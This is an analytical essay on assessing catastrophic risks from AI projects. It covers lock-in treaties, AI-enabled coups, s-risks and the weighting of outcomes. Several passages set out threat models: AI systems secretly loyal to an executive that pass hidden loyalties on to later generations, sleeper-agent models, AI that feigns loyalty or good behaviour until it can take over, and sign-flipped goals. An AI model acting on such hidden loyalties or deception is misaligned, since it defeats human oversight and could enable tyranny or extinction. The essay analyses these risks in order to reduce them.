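Some good agreements would not be renewed if they expired. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that certain deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out. For example, two powers with equal chances of winning a race into space might agree to split the stars evenly. If the agreement expired after one of them had pulled ahead, the leader would have little reason to sign again. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the parties to such deals show that they understand them, stake only a limited share of future resources, and have a way to void any deal that was clearly misconceived from the start. A deal that can be voided in this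 way could satisfy the error-correction rule but would fail a strict requirement that agreements expire.

Somebody would also have to enforce expiry worldwide. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to restrain competition and protect moral debate could itself freeze values in place. A council that could strike down any country's laws would need limits on its own power, including an expiry date.

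| Treaty | Count lost error correction | Count lack of consent | Require expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are property for ever, approved by a large majority | Counts | Does not count | Not allowed |
| Digital minds can vote for ever, approved by a large majority | Counts | Does not count | Not allowed |
| Two governments impose a treaty that others can later amend | Only the chance that amendment fails | Counts | Not allowed without an expiry date |
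| Digital minds are property for 20 years, but their owners control renewal | Counts in so far as renewal is a formality | Depends on who approved it | Allowed |

The error-correction rule handles these cases best, and drafters can combine it with expiry clauses by treating the clauses as safety measures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a project leads to a treaty on digital minds. If half of such treaties would be impossible to correct, the project has a 5% risk of lock-in and fails a 1% threshold. If expiry clauses and independent research cut that share to 4%, the risk falls to 0.4%, which leaves 0.6% for all other counted outcomes. If the drafters had left lock-in off the list, the assessors would have counted no risk in either case, and a clause that owners could easily evade would have satisfied the rule as well as an effective one.

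## Adding extreme concentration of power

Extreme concentration of power needs its own entry in the budget because it is neither value lock-in nor disempowerment in Bales's sense. Value lock-in makes an answer permanent, as a treaty about digital minds would do for one question. Someone who commanded enough obedient AI systems could decide every question and change those decisions from one day to the next, so the only thing that stayed fixed would be who decides.

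### How AI could replace people who refuse

In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Tom Davidson explains why anyone planning a coup has needed other people's cooperation. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over who soldiers expect to win. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid killing their comrades. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, everyone concludes that the coup has succeeded, and a tenth of the army can defeat the rest. But the winners still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society.

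*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could remove this protection.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a country close to war hurriedly buys robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson is not confident that a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president. Loyal AI could also replace civil servants, including those who run elections, and eventually the ruler's own allies.

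AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might replace the engineers with obedient AI systems and order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on, until systems with the same loyalty were running weapons. Davidson thinks 10% of an army's machines would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although today's versions are crude and easy to expose. A real plot would be much harder to carry out. Davidson expects an automated army to use hundreds of different AI systems, and military inspectors would be looking for sabotage.

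Finally, a few people could have the strongest AI to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could be an enormous advantage. An executive with exclusive access could ask millions of AI workers to hack the army's robots, or to design and build a private force of drones, with no human employees there to report it.

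Some people would gain such power without a coup. Davidson thinks the rulers of autocracies such as China and Russia are at least halfway there, and that AI could take them the rest of the way. Wealth could also lead to such power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even if everyone follows the same growth path. A licence to build superintelligence could also give its holder such power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI will determine what happens next. Whether the project then handed power back would be its own choice.

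Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". Part of his reasoning is that a coup by a company would require an executive to decide to do something egregious and the plan to succeed technically. He gives each step about a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%. He also wonders whether the total should be higher, because a president could attempt a coup too.

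### What degree of concentration should count

Power is already unequally distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If every increase in inequality of power counted against the risk budget, no project could stay within it.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The entrenchment condition matters most for a budget. It excludes a company that dominates the AI market if a legislature can still break it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly requires anyone who predicts catastrophe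 from concentrated power to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

A coup in one country doesn't automatically count either. Davidson observes that a permanent dictatorship in a weak country would be awful for its people but might have little effect on the long-term future. Whoever seized power in the country that leads in AI, however, might go on to control the rest of the world. Assessors should therefore estimate both the chance of a coup and the chance that it would lead to unchecked global power. If they accepted Davidson's 10% for an American coup and thought one such coup in five would lead to that outcome, they would count 2% against the budget, plus something for coups elsewhere.

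A ruler might also seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later push the ruler aside. Assessors should count that future under disempowerment alone, because AI ends up in charge.

Assessors could start measuring concentration with the four sources of power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished, which the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* (2026) applies to AI. The post notes that people can convert one kind of power into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but that the four are surprisingly independent. For example, a senior FBI official may be powerful without being rich or famous.

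| Source of power | What assessors could measure |
|---|---|
| Economic | The largest shares of world output, AI chips and computing capacity that one actor controls |
| Military | The smallest number of people who could together order enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup |
| Political | Whether courts, legislatures or voters can still remove the people in charge |
| Ideological | The share of people who rely on one group's AI for news and advice |

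Economic shares are the easiest to find. 80,000 Hours reports that no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output, and no company for as much as 1%. The AI industry is far more concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

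Such shares are useful warnings but poor tests, because Nvidia cannot overrule a government with its 83%, while a plotter with a tenth of an army might overthrow one. The military measure is more relevant because it shows how many people would have to agree before a coup could start. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage one. Inspectors could check this by tracing who can give orders to which machines, and by running an exercise in which one commander issues an illegal order. They would also have to include civilian robots and factories that someone could quickly convert to military use.

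### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human dictator might do more damage than a misaligned AI, which would be a reason not to give this outcome a low weight. He begins by comparing ordinary AI systems with ordinary people, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. His reason is that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely.

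However, an AI that takes over the world is unusual, because a takeover suggests that its training went badly wrong. Davidson replies that developers train AI both to have good values and to accept human control. A takeover is strong evidence that the training to accept control failed, but weaker evidence that the training in good values failed, because an AI might have good values and still refuse human control.

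Humans who seize power are not typical either. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness). Such people might hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. They might also make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals, although a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid such mistakes.

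Davidson sees weaknesses in his own argument. Many leaders are cruel in order to keep power, and they would have less reason to be cruel if they could never lose it. Future AI systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and might then fill the future with activity that is worthless to people. He still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

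Several people disagreed when he posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One pointed out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. For instance, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the measuring rulers in the pictures. As systems grow more complex, their mistaken goals might make no sense to people. Another argued that good behaviour in training proves little, since a sufficiently capable AI would behave well whatever its goals until it had a chance to take over.

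One commenter argued that even a monstrous human ruler would probably keep some people alive, because beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, whether love, admiration or fear. Unlike an extinct species, the survivors might one day recover their freedom. Someone else replied that a dictator with advanced AI could replace human company with machines that were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed human helpers.

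The commenters also disagreed about how far the harm from a tyrant would reach. A tyrant's cruelty might be worst nearby and hardly reach other galaxies, because few people have strong wishes about places they will never see. But a tyrant who wanted to live as long as physics allows might seize all the matter within reach and leave none for anyone else.

Evan Hubinger thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, Davidson may be right, but if it is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have much worse values. His point favours the critics, because AI takeover is more likely if alignment is hard. The critics' case is strongest on extinction, since few people want everyone dead and an indifferent AI might kill everyone as a side effect, while Davidson's is strongest on deliberate cruelty.

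The weight will therefore vary with one's ethical view. Someone with a person-affecting view has reason to fear the AI more, because a human ruler is likelier to leave people alive, while someone with a suffering-focused view has reason to fear a human ruler more. On the total view, much depends on what the ruler does with the rest of the universe. 80,000 Hours adds that a secure ruler might share enormous wealth, or might have taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. Drafters can lower the weight to reflect the chance of a kind ruler, but assessors should still count the full probability of extreme concentration of power against the budget, as with a benevolent guardian.

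A very low weight would have the odd result that a coup might count as an improvement. A reader raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, after Davidson and his co-authors wrote that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. If AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the future's value, the expected loss is 20% of that value. If a human seized power first and ended the race, the loss would be only 10%.

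One co-author replied that the two risks are not independent. A coup leader has to trust AI with enough power to capture a country, while few people can supervise it. If the AI then hands over that power as promised, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the chance of AI takeover in such a world is only 5%, the coup would double the expected loss from 5% to 10%. Another participant was less reassured, because a misaligned AI might find a human figurehead useful for a while. The co-author accepted that anyone who believes the one-tenth figure must check whether each measure against coups makes AI takeover more likely.

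### One licensed project or several

Most measures against coups also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. An audit for hidden loyalties to a chief executive might also find goals that nobody intended. Davidson told AXRP that the two aims conflict over whether to have one AI project or several.

A single project has no domestic rival to beat, so it can spend longer on safety, and it may be easier to protect from theft. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single project, concedes that high safety standards are harder to coordinate when development is decentralised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could make both careless enough to lose control of AI. A single project under both governments could end that race, but an American monopoly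 would not.

The same monopoly would make a coup easier. Outside auditors would understand far less about hidden loyalties than the project did, and its own AI auditors might have the same hidden loyalty they were checking for. The project would have no competitors to push it into sharing its best models. If it supplied all the army's AI, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every weapon.

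A hypothetical council with a 1% threshold receives two applications. One is from a single project that would have a legal monopoly. The other is from three companies that would work under common safety rules and inspect one another's systems. The figures are invented.

| | Single project | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Extreme concentration of power | 1.5% | 0.2% |
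| Total if concentration does not count | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Total if concentration counts in full | 1.9% | 0.9% |

If concentration of power is not on the list, both applications pass and the monopoly looks safer. A council that wanted the lowest risk would choose the monopoly and accept a 1.5% chance of unchecked rule without discussing that risk. If concentration counts in full, the monopoly fails and the three companies pass.

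The weight can reverse this result. Let *w* be the weight of extreme concentration, and give the outcomes in the first row a weight of 1 for simplicity. The two applications are equally risky when

$$0.4 + 1.5w = 0.7 + 0.2w$$

which gives a *w* of about 0.23. At a weight of 0.1, the monopoly scores 0.55% and the three companies 0.72%, so the monopoly is safer after all. Between 0.23 and 0.4, both pass but the three companies are safer. Above 0.4, the monopoly fails. The dispute over whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI could therefore decide who receives the licence.

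Nobody has good estimates of the real figures. Hadshar and Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They would rather improve whichever arrangement exists than campaign for a particular one. Davidson also thinks a carefully designed single project could pose less risk of a coup than today's lightly regulated companies, although several well-regulated projects would probably pose even less.

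Counting extreme concentration of power would reward changes that make it less likely. Forethought suggests that a central project could let several organisations sell access to the systems it trains, and accept oversight from legislators, courts and allied countries. Different human teams could control different stages of development, so that no single executive could plant a hidden loyalty in the systems. If these measures cut the single project's concentration risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, its total risk would fall to 0.9%, which is within the budget.

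### Leaving tyranny to ordinary politics

Many people would object that countries already have constitutions, courts, elections and competition law to prevent tyranny. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, asked whether checks and balances would prevent all this, and whether the worry depended on extreme assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Hadshar's own profile accepts that existing institutions might cope. Powerful people will fight to keep what they have, and most voters would lose from a dictatorship. On this view, a panel of AI experts has no special knowledge of tyranny and should stick to the dangers it understands.

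But loyal machines could replace the officials and soldiers who carry out these institutions' decisions. A court could then rule against the president with no effect. Rapid AI progress would make this worse by leaving legislators little time to respond, but automation alone could shift power even if no company gained a decisive lead. Strong institutions justify a lower estimate of the risk, but assessors still have reason to include it on the list.

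The fear of partisan use is harder to answer. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the danger by installing allies to supervise AI companies and acting against people they dislike. *The coup that arrived early*, a critique of Forethought's report, similarly warns that institutions meant to prevent these risks may be reproducing them. For example, closer government oversight of a company could make a corporate coup harder but a presidential coup easier. Talk of coups might also lead ambitious people to consider one, or persuade them to act before their rivals do.

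Drafters can limit the abuse by making assessors judge arrangements rather than people. Assessors could check, for example, how many people must approve an order to a robot battalion. That is a matter of fact, and their findings should be the same whichever party is in power. Nobody can reliably tell whether a chief executive or a president secretly wants to be a dictator, and asking invites slander. The rule should also apply to governments' own projects. This would be awkward for the American and Chinese governments on the council that Scher and colleagues propose, because their leaders would be among the people best placed to seize power. Neither government should choose the assessors who examine its own project.

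## Adding astronomical suffering

A cruel ruler whom nobody could remove, of the kind Davidson fears, might take away people's freedom and, with enough computing power, also create trillions of new victims and keep them in torment. The other outcomes on the list take away something valuable, such as people's lives or their control over the future. A future with astronomical suffering could be worse than one with nobody in it, because it adds something terrible.

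### What counts as astronomical

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) measures an s-risk against all the suffering in Earth's past and counts only severe suffering. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), does the same. Earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) compared the amount of suffering in an s-risk with the future suffering that people expect and could influence.

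A budget should compare an outcome's suffering with past suffering on Earth. If it used expected suffering as the baseline instead, then as the outlook got worse, fewer outcomes would count against the budget. Greaves's formula has the same fault in a dangerous world.

Space settlement makes suffering on an astronomical scale possible. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, nearly 100,000 times the number of humans ever born.

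A future can meet this definition and still be good overall. Althaus and Gloor imagine 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, because only one being in ten billion is unhappy. On the total view, the loss is far less than half the value of a good future. The suffering might also end after a century, as it does in Greaves's case of the sadist. Drafters who want to count such futures have to list them explicitly, because the general test would not cover them.

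### How it could happen

Suffering on this scale could happen without anyone intending it. Baumann (2017) compares the danger to factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built robots or software workers might give them pain for the same reason. They might have little joy to make up for it. According to one psychological theory, fear and anger prompt specific responses to specific problems, while joy leads to play, which builds skills and friendships. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI running a command economy might need its workers to avoid mistakes but not to make friends.

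An AI could also simulate people to study their psychology, or replay the evolution of life, including the pain of wild animals. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, deleting or mistreating them would be what Bostrom calls mind crime. Even an AI that disliked suffering might create it if avoiding it took too long. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might use workers that suffer rather than wait for a design that suffers less.

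Efficiency can also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor quote a writer who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and expects meat grown from cells to replace factory farms once it is cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. Robin Hanson similarly expects digital copies of human workers to be generally happy. But his prediction depends on happy minds being the most productive, and nobody knows whether they would be.

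Threats are another possible cause of astronomical suffering. If two superintelligent powers came into conflict and only one cared about suffering, the other could create vast numbers of minds and threaten to torture them unless it got its way. Nobody would be hurt if the threat worked, but if it failed, the power that made it might carry it out to make its next threat more believable. Redwood Research's Greenblatt thought such motives unlikely, but added that threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

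Some people would also cause suffering for pleasure. Romans watched gladiators die. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of characters that feel nothing, and Sotala and Gloor worry that characters in future games could be sentient. They also describe a generous plan in which the first superintelligence gives every living person a planet or galaxy and sets no rules about what happens there. If one owner in a million were a sadist, sadists would own about 8,000 of these planets or galaxies.

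Finally, developers might align an AI almost correctly. Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering gives two examples of such a "near miss". In one, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses a plus or minus sign, so the AI creates whatever people most abhor. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, though people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the campaign chairman's email account. In the other example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each of these minds would suffer far less than the victims of a reversed sign, because the AI would not be trying to hurt them.

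Even perfect alignment might not prevent astronomical suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, published in July 2026, warns that an AI faithful to today's values could make today's indifference to suffering permanent. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI aligned with those Victorians' values would have withheld anaesthesia from women in labour.

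### Why preventing extinction can make it more likely

An empty world contains no suffering, so anything that helps humanity survive also raises the chance of a terrible future. Suppose that astronomical suffering occurs in 1% of the futures in which humanity survives and in none of those in which it goes extinct. If a safety measure cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, the risk of astronomical suffering rises from 0.9% to 0.95%. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which are horrific. They also suggest that disaster shelters might make the future worse on average if the survivors rebuilt a civilisation with worse values and fiercer arms races.

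This arithmetic is too simple for AI, because an AI that killed everyone could still fill the galaxy with suffering workers. Preventing such a takeover would reduce the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor expect most alignment research to reduce both, since hardly anyone wants an AI to cause suffering.

Partial success at alignment is more worrying. Tomasik points out that there would be almost no risk of a near miss if developers did no alignment work, because nobody would have aimed the AI at human values, and no risk if they did the work perfectly. The risk is greatest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now move developers towards that point or away from it. Tomasik is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than indifferent AIs, since nothing in an indifferent AI's goals would stop it from simulating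 people in agony. Near misses are a weak argument for abandoning alignment research, but developers have good reason to check what a partly aligned system would do.

A budget that counted only extinction would discourage such checks, because assessors would have no reason to ask what survivors' lives would be like.

### Keeping AI far from fates worse than death

A hyperexistential risk is a risk of AI doing something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes designing an AI to be so unlike any system that would do this that no small error could turn it into one.

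Tomasik took the reversed-sign case from this proposal. An AI that contains a complete description V of what people value also contains a description of what they most dread, and an AI that maximises −V differs from it by a single sign. The description also makes blackmail easier, because a hostile power could use it to work out which threat would affect the AI most.

The designers could try adding a decoy, a rule that the worst possible thing in the universe is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe in paper, and a blackmailer would threaten to do the same. Yudkowsky explains that this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would ever make such paper if its rule did not mention it, so it would delete the rule from its successors. The designers might do better with a decoy that would happen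 occasionally anyway, because the AI would then have a reason to keep the rule.

Yudkowsky prefers not to give early systems a complete account of human values. These systems would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects their operators had not approved. The people labelling the training examples could label both death and fates worse than death "bad", so that the systems would not learn the difference from the labels.

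A system that knew less about what people wanted could make extinction somewhat more likely, because it might miss a fatal side effect that its operators had also overlooked. Suppose one design has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing astronomical torment, while a more cautious design has a 0.6% chance of extinction and a 0.001% chance of torment. A council that counted only extinction would choose the first. The second is better for anyone who thinks the torment would be clearly worse than extinction, because it adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 0.099 points of torment risk.

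Yudkowsky thinks developers can keep an AI much further from causing torment than from causing extinction. A simple failure could lead any AI powerful enough to save the world to destroy it instead, so developers cannot get far from that danger. Very few goals would lead an AI to seek extreme suffering, which makes those goals easier to avoid. However, this reasoning applies much better to deliberate torment than to suffering among workers, because an AI with almost any goal might find workers useful.

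The proposal also predates today's language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of the fates people fear. Developers can hardly keep that knowledge from the models, but they can still try to keep it out of the models' goals. As a further safeguard, Sotala and Gloor suggest a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the backup, because rival superintelligences could then control the AI by threatening to create more suffering.

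### What the estimates are worth

None of these works gives a numerical probability of astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor call it comparable to the probability of extinction but put a figure on neither. Althaus and Gloor call it "significant", and Baumann calls it "not negligible". In the forum discussion *How likely are s-risks*, the questioner asked for published estimates, then for just an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. The main reply gave no number. It said there was no consensus and that people commonly thought such outcomes very unlikely compared with extinction or successful alignment.

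The one-in-a-million figure in Tomasik's essay comes from a hypothetical calculation, not a forecast. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent only that millionth, while reversing the sign of that goal would produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversed sign were more than one in a million, teaching the AI this goal would do more harm than good. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not endorse its conclusion.

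The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) comes closest to a forecast. It asked how soon after the first digital mind such minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans, and the median answer was 10 years. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance in the first decade, and the survey left the probability of a catastrophe for them to future work. The 10-year figure suggests that a council might have little time to correct a mistake, but it does not indicate how likely a mistake is.

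The argument for a substantial probability is that astronomical suffering could happen in many separate ways. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to almost 1%. But if each route has a chance of one in a million, they add up to only one in 100,000. Assessors cannot work out how likely each route is from the number of routes, and each route depends on several things going wrong. For instance, one route requires that digital workers can suffer, that their pain is useful to whoever runs them, and that nobody with the power to help them cares enough to do so.

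History provides better evidence. Evolution produced vast suffering among wild animals without anyone intending it, and people have since caused more through factory farming. A 2026 newsletter from 80,000 Hours argues that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago, especially since past societies often failed to recognize their own. It adds that extreme suffering already exists alongside great abundance.

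On the other side, Sotala and Gloor report Bostrom's early view that a civilisation able to settle space could probably make its people's lives worth living. They also cite Carl Shulman's argument that a world with even slightly more kindness than cruelty could contain more happiness than suffering if some people use their resources to create as much pleasure as possible. That is a reason to doubt that suffering will outweigh happiness across the whole future, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a rich and mostly happy civilisation will contain an astronomical number of victims.

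### How much priority suffering should have

People who agreed on the probabilities might still disagree about what to do. Some weigh happiness and suffering equally, some give suffering extra but finite weight, and some think that no amount of happiness can make up for torment. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades of bad future, which show where these views differ. The table assumes that the unhappy lives are lives of torment.

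| Future | If happiness and suffering count alike | If torment has absolute priority |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of a vast population is in torment | Better than extinction if enough others are happy | Worse than extinction |
| Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones for a time | Better than extinction if enough happy lives follow | Worse than extinction |
| Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all of time | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction |

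For someone who gives suffering finite extra weight, the answer depends on an exchange rate, meaning how many happy lives it takes to make up for one life of torment. Althaus and Gloor's example has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Someone who required a thousand happy lives, or even a million, to make up for each life of torment would still prefer that future to extinction. This middle position is therefore closer to the first view when victims are rare and closer to the absolute view when they are common.

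Knutsson gives an argument for treating suffering as special. A driver may be right to put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by speeding to get an injured person to hospital, but not by speeding only to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks that risking a terrible future to create happy lives is like speeding for the passenger's pleasure. The victims could not consent, and they would not be the people who stood to benefit, because a good future and a bad one would contain different people. Knutsson also denies that a lifeless planet is a disaster or that anyone needs to do anything about it.

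This argument is persuasive against creating a huge population merely to increase total happiness. It is less persuasive against preventing extinction, which also saves eight billion people from dying. Some people alive today are in agony, so anyone who gives absolute priority to preventing torment might also have to accept what few people would, that a painless end to the world is preferable however well everyone else is doing.

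Counting happiness and suffering alike also has uncomfortable consequences. Sotala and Gloor note that classical utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, might accept an astronomical number of victims if this made an even larger number of happy lives possible. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

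People on all sides can still agree to put astronomical suffering on the list, since none of them wants it for its own sake. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* similarly treats keeping a safe distance from the very worst futures as common ground. The sides disagree about how much extinction risk to accept in order to reduce the risk of such suffering. Knutsson says that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of large-scale suffering. Read literally, this would forbid the safety measure that halved extinction risk and raised the suffering risk by only 0.05 percentage points. But Knutsson has less drastic cases in mind and recommends measures that should reduce both risks, such as preventing great wars.

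### Stopping a tiny probability from deciding everything

If astronomical suffering is included in the same sum as extinction, it could outweigh everything else. Suppose an assessor thinks it would be a trillion times worse than extinction and has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Multiplying these guesses makes it a thousand times as important as certain extinction. Another assessor might put the chance a thousand times lower. No evidence could settle which was right, so whoever chose the guess would in effect decide whether the project went ahead.

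Philosophers call this problem Pascal's wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Baumann replies that it does not arise here, because the probability of astronomical suffering is not tiny. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds, more generally, that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. These are good reasons to keep astronomical suffering on the list, but they would not help a council that has to put a number into a formula and has no reliable one.

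A separate cap avoids the multiplication, because the council would not have to say how many times worse than extinction astronomical suffering would be. It would decide the highest chance of such suffering it could accept and reject any project above it, however low the project's other risks were. A one-in-a-billion guess would fall below any cap the council was likely to adopt and would not affect the rest of the budget. A cap should also appeal to people who give suffering high priority, because a developer could not make up for a greater risk of it by reducing the risk of extinction.

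The assessors would still have to judge whether a project was above or below the cap. With evidence this weak, they could offer only a wide range, and the council would have to decide in advance what to do if the cap fell inside that range. They could learn more from the project itself by asking whether one error could reverse the AI's goals, how the AI would respond to threats of torture, and who could use it to create digital minds without anyone else's permission.

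### When nobody knows whether AI can suffer

Most scenarios with enough victims to count as astronomical involve digital minds. If such minds cannot feel anything, those scenarios are harmless. Baumann notes that there is no reliable way to detect sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, in systems very unlike human brains. Many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise it in animals for thousands of years. Sotala and Gloor reason that if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of them by accident, but such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

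Leaving astronomical suffering off the list until scientists understand sentience would amount to assuming that the probability of digital suffering is zero. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that if people wrongly dismissed sentient AIs, billions or even trillions of them could suffer more than humans have ever made others suffer. As with the AIs that MacAskill expects companies to train not to ask for rights, their silence would not be evidence that they were content.

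A better approach is to include the uncertainty about sentience in the estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a project leads to trillions of digital workers in conditions that would be torment if the workers could feel. An assessor who put the chance that they could feel at 20% would count 1% against the cap. An assessor who put it at 2% would count 0.1%, and one who put it at 50% would count 2.5%. The choice of assessor could therefore decide whether the project stays under the cap. A council could reduce this problem by having a separate panel publish one range for the chance of sentience in each type of system and requiring all assessors to use it, which would stop developers from seeking out a sceptical assessor.

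Developers could also lower the risk without solving the problem of consciousness. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into whether minds could be motivated by different degrees of pleasure instead of by pain, an idea they take from the philosopher David Pearce. If better designs and working conditions cut the 5% to 0.5%, the amount counted against the cap would fall tenfold, whatever the chance that the workers could feel.

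## Weighting outcomes that are not equally bad

A council that set a separate cap for astronomical suffering would still have to add the probabilities of four outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment, value lock-in and extreme concentration of power. It could count each probability in full, which treats the outcomes as equally bad, or weight each one by how bad the outcome is.

### A list or a scale

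A yes-or-no list is easy to apply, and developers can't argue over how much a listed outcome should count. But it treats outcomes just above and just below the cut-off very differently. If the list includes anything that would destroy more than half the value of a good future, a dictatorship that destroys 51% of that value counts as much as extinction, while one that destroys 49% doesn't count at all. Developers also get no credit for replacing a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of permanent rule by a benevolent guardian, though most people would call that an improvement.

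The best-known defence of sorting futures into two groups is Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Bostrom defines this as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. A council that followed it would give every existential catastrophe a weight of 1 and every other outcome a weight of 0.

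Bostrom has said that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy in their paper for Forethought. In their version, the value of the future will almost certainly be close to either zero or some very high figure, and nothing people do can move it to a value in between. If that is true, there is little reason to give bad outcomes different weights.

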